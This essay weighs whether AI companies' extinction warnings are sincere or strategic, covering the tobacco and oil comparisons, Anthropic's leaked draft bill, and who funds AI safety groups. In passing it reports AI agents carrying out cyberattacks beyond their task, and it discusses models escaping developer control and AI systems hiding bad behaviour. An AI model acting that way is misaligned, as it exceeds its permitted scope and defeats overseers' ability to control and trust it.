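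These examples have some weaknesses. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for ten years before resigning to speak freely. Alexander also isn't a neutral judge of Kokotajlo, with whom he co-wrote a well-known forecast, *AI 2027*. And a list of worried people can't establish that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. That would require asking both groups the same question. Still, Bengio's case alone makes it hard to believe that the companies invented the idea.

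The second reason is stronger. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the danger from superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, Sam Altman called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and said governments should regulate it. Musk compared AI to summoning a demon in 2014. Alexander says Musk had no business ventures in AI at the time, although Musk had already invested in DeepMind, by his own account to keep an eye on it. Altman proposed an AI laboratory to Musk about three months after his own warning. Neither detail weakens the argument much, since nobody in 2013 or 2015 could have been advertising a chatbot.

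However, holding a belief early doesn't explain why someone repeats it at a particular moment. Newport told an interviewer that in spring 2026, around the time OpenAI and Anthropic began talking to bankers about going public, executives softened their predictions of job losses and then turned to warnings about self-improving AI. Amodei gives a different reason for his more urgent tone. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said his view had hardened because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task. Both accounts fit the public dates, but emails about when to publish the warnings might show which is right.

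The third reason, that it would be stupid for the companies to advertise their products by warning of extinction, has plenty of support. Smith compares the companies to a door-to-door salesman whose microwave oven will paralyse the customer's family and might kill everyone on Earth. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes a poll in which nearly 8 in 10 Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Zvi adds that the companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, which is hard to reconcile with using it as advertising. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

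But companies sometimes adopt stupid plans. Coca-Cola planned its exercise network, which ended in embarrassment. A message that repels voters can also attract other people, such as recruits. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. A reputation for taking the danger seriously therefore helps Anthropic hire people, even if Amodei believes his own warnings.

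Alexander's reply works against anyone who thinks the companies made the danger up, but the more careful critics don't claim this. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan is unlikely and that executives simply noticed how effective the story was. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that technology leaders now believe their own myth. Even The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, which is hostile to nearly everybody who warns about AI, grants that most of them are sincere. The sugar industry's Harvard scientists were sincere too, and the industry still gained from paying them to write. A company that finds a sincere belief useful can choose when and how loudly to publicise it, and what to leave out.

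### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Cigarette companies denied that their products did harm, whereas some AI companies say publicly that theirs might. Kayser-Bril draws this contrast and calls the AI companies' strategy radically new. The difference also changes what evidence is needed to show deception. Judge Kessler could compare the cigarette companies' public statements with what their staff had written in private. The equivalent for manufactured alarm would be private papers in which AI executives dismissed the danger, and none of these critics cites any.

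A company can benefit from a warning it gives. After the American government required a warning label on every cigarette pack from 1966, manufacturers cited the label in court to argue that smokers had known the risk.

Oil companies may be a closer parallel. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* recalls that before the 2015 Paris climate talks, Shell, Saudi Aramco and others announced their support for an effective agreement. Many companies had stopped disputing the danger in general and backed a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way of introducing, but they kept lobbying against particular laws.

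In August 2026 dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that AI-assisted cyberattacks would soon threaten hospitals and water plants, and asked governments to pay for defences. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* quotes J. B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen, who replied that a threat serious enough to demand urgent help is serious enough for binding rules. The point is fair, but it treats dozens of companies as one. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported the bill while OpenAI objected to its wording on AI. Anyone who suspects that a company's warnings are insincere therefore has to compare them with that company's lobbying.

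### Anthropic's draft bill

A leak made it possible to apply this comparison to Anthropic. In June 2026, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for regulating the most powerful models (Anthropic, 2026). In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, AI agents acting against people's wishes could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic's staff had been showing to members of Congress. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes further proposals that Amodei published on 30 November.

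| | June framework | October draft bill | November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | No broad override |
| Blocking a model | Several options, including orders from an agency or a court | Only a federal court in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Government power to block models judged unsafe |
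| Outside evaluators | Explore licensing and shared funding | Register with the department; developers may pay them | Work inside companies with access like an employee's |

According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal body could suspend a model. The damage Amodei had described in September was far above $1 billion, but a judge might not consider a danger six months away imminent.

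Many people who worry about AI were angry about the draft bill, and Zvi collects their objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that the bill would probably make it even harder for a court to stop a dangerous model. The bill would require judges to weigh the harm to the developer, and it seemed to bar states from suspending models themselves. Alex Bores asked how anyone could watch the summer's incidents and still think a plan from June was enough.

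Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, was less critical. He called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act already before the House of Representatives. He also saw a good-faith reason to limit the government's powers, since a president who disliked an AI company could abuse them. Anthropic had grounds to fear this, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced the suspension in June.

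Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered on 18 October that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would change it (*Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026)). In a fuller statement, which Zvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino said that the $1 billion and 50-person limits came from California law. He added that the draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its public release. He promised to reconsider the limits and to look for ways to stop companies from picking lenient evaluators.

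Borrowing the limits from California's SB 53 is a weaker defence than it sounds, because SB 53 uses them to define the risks that developers must assess and disclose, whereas the draft used them to decide when the government could act. The override is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had published four months earlier. Mulgan's word "feint" partly fits, since the company privately asked for weaker rules than its public statements had led people to expect. But the bill would still have required testing, incident reports and outside evaluation, and a company that only wanted to block regulation had no need to write a bill.

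The draft is evidence against the simplest version of the regulatory capture argument. A company using fear to shut out its rivals would want strict licensing and an easy way to block models, and critics attacked the draft for lacking both. The June framework would cover only developers that use more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train a model and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt, while Anthropic would have to comply. Anthropic had also praised SB 53 for exempting smaller companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, nevertheless complained that the draft's definition of an advanced model could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

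Other proposals more clearly serve Anthropic's commercial interests. Amodei wants tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China and measures against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both would hold back Anthropic's competitors. He may also be right that they would make the world safer, and the proposals should be judged on whether they would.

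The leaked bill shows what Anthropic was willing to ask for but, unlike the cigarette companies' memos, not what the company's leaders believe about the danger. Someone who thought AI might kill everyone could still have written it because they feared a hostile government, hoped to win votes in a divided Congress, or were concerned for the business.

### Who pays for the warnings

Critics of AI sceptics often point to money from technology companies, and anyone who accepts that test has to apply it to AI safety groups too. *Follow the Power*, a partisan article by amuse on X, applied it to them after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Calvin, Kokotajlo and another advocate had shared his post within 15 minutes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, lists recommended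 grants for 2025 of $516,000 to Calvin's organisation and more than $2 million to Kokotajlo's. In 2021, Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic, joined by Dustin Moskovitz, another large donor to AI safety work.

This is a real conflict of interest, and groups that take the money should disclose it as readily as they expect sceptics to. The article admits that no document shows Tallinn directing anybody. It also claims that the organisations have the same financial origins as the company they warn about, but their conduct doesn't suggest that they work for Anthropic. Calvin, whose employer had received the fund's support, became one of the fiercest critics of Anthropic's bill. In November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped to found, signed a statement accusing the company of exploiting its reputation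 for safety. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* reports that the leaders of several other AI safety groups also signed it.

Donors can influence a debate without giving orders, by choosing whom to pay. Suppose 20 of 100 equally qualified researchers are worried about AI, and each of the 100 writes one paper a year about it. If a donor pays the worried 20 to write three each, that fifth of the researchers will produce 60 of 140 papers, or 43 per cent. Every paper may be honest and correct. A company that paid only the unworried would distort the literature in the other direction, and a reader would have to correct for both.

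The amounts may soon grow. In *The Flood*, Leicht expected employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich when their employers sold shares to the public, and expected many of them to spend some of the money on AI safety advocacy. He supports such spending but warns that it will raise suspicion if it all goes to a handful of groups. A donor who holds AI shares also profits when AI companies do well, so an organisation that takes such money has a reason to prefer careful development to a ban. Kayser-Bril's employer, AlgorithmWatch, also has an interest, because it works on present harms and gains when people pay more attention to them.

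Tests of evidence should apply to both sides too. Coxon told a reporter that Anthropic was not yet cutting corners, and he produced no hidden data, so his resignation is good evidence that he was worried but only weak evidence that he was right. Miller's condition that critics must ask for obtainable evidence also works in reverse. Someone who treats an AI system's bad behaviour as proof of danger, and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something, has ruled out every reassuring result in advance. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders could hold him to that only if he said beforehand what evidence would persuade him.
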